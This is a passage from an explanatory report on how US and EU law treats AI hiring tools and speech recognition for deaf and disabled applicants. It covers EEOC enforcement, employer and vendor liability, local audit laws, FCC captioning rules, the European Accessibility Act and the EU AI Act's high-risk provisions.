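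HR Dive reports that the EEOC took down its documents on AI and workplace discrimination after President Trump's executive orders on AI. A law firm cited by HR Dive says employers are still liable for AI tools that screen people out because of a disability, even if another company built the tool. HireVue also says in its guide that employers are ultimately responsible for hiring decisions under most employment laws. D.K.'s lawyers argue that HireVue shares this responsibility because it acts as an employment agency and as an agent of employers.

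The EEOC still brings disability cases. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's annual review, counts 34 ADA lawsuits in the 2025 fiscal year. *EEOC alleges UPS ghosted deaf applicant who needed an interpreter* (Romero, 2026) describes a case in which the agency alleges that UPS failed to provide an interpreter for a deaf applicant's orientation. No speech recogniser was involved, but the duty would be the same if UPS had offered inadequate automatic captions instead.

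States and cities add rules about automated hiring:

| Place | In force since | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 2020 | Employers must explain AI analysis of video interviews and get applicants' consent |
| New York City | 2023 | Employers must have automated hiring tools audited for bias and notify applicants |
| California | October 2025 | Civil-rights regulations cover AI in employment |

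K&L Gates' *California Employment Law Update for 2026* gives the California date. New York's audits compare results by sex and by race or ethnicity, so a tool could pass an audit even if it failed every deaf applicant. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 but postponed its start.

#### Captioning rules

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, requires television captions to be accurate, synchronised with the sound, complete and well placed on the screen. These standards, adopted in 2014, set no numerical error limit and make some allowance for live programmes. Broadcasters can use speech recognition if the captions meet the standards. The rules also cover online video that has already appeared on American television with captions, but not most video made only for the internet.

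Captioned telephone services, which display the other person's words to someone with hearing loss, show how regulators weigh speed against accuracy. The FCC oversees a fund that pays for these services. Human assistants used to produce the captions, often by repeating the caller's words to a recogniser. In 2018 the FCC decided that the fund could also pay for captions from speech recognition alone. Automatic captions can appear faster and do not require a stranger to listen to the call. But their quality varies with the caller's accent and speech, and the user has no control over who calls.

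#### The European Accessibility Act

The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025 to certain consumer products and services, including computers, smartphones, payment terminals, banking and online shopping. Companies may keep using some older products to deliver their services until June 2030, and very small service companies are exempt.

The Act requires any listed product that uses speech to provide alternatives to speech and voice input for communication and control. A payment terminal that accepted only spoken commands would break this rule, however accurate its recogniser. The Act's rule on television subtitles is weaker. Services that give access to programmes must transmit subtitles in full and in time with the picture, but this does not ensure that the words are right. The Act does not list job interviews, so an applicant in D.K.'s position would have to rely on European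 and national law against discrimination at work.

#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their developers must use sufficiently representative data, state how accurate the system is, allow for human oversight, and meet EU accessibility requirements. Employers must tell applicants when they use such a system.

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for hiring systems until December 2027 at the latest, so the original date may no longer apply. A separate ban on inferring people's emotions at work, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, has applied since February 2025 and could affect interview software that judges a candidate's mood from tone of voice.

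The Act's definition of high risk may not cover the speech recogniser itself. It exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, and a company could argue that turning speech into text is such a task. Software that scores the applicant would not qualify for the exemption. An employer could therefore buy a transcription tool that falls outside the high-risk rules and have its own staff judge candidates from the transcripts, which would still get half of a deaf applicant's words wrong.
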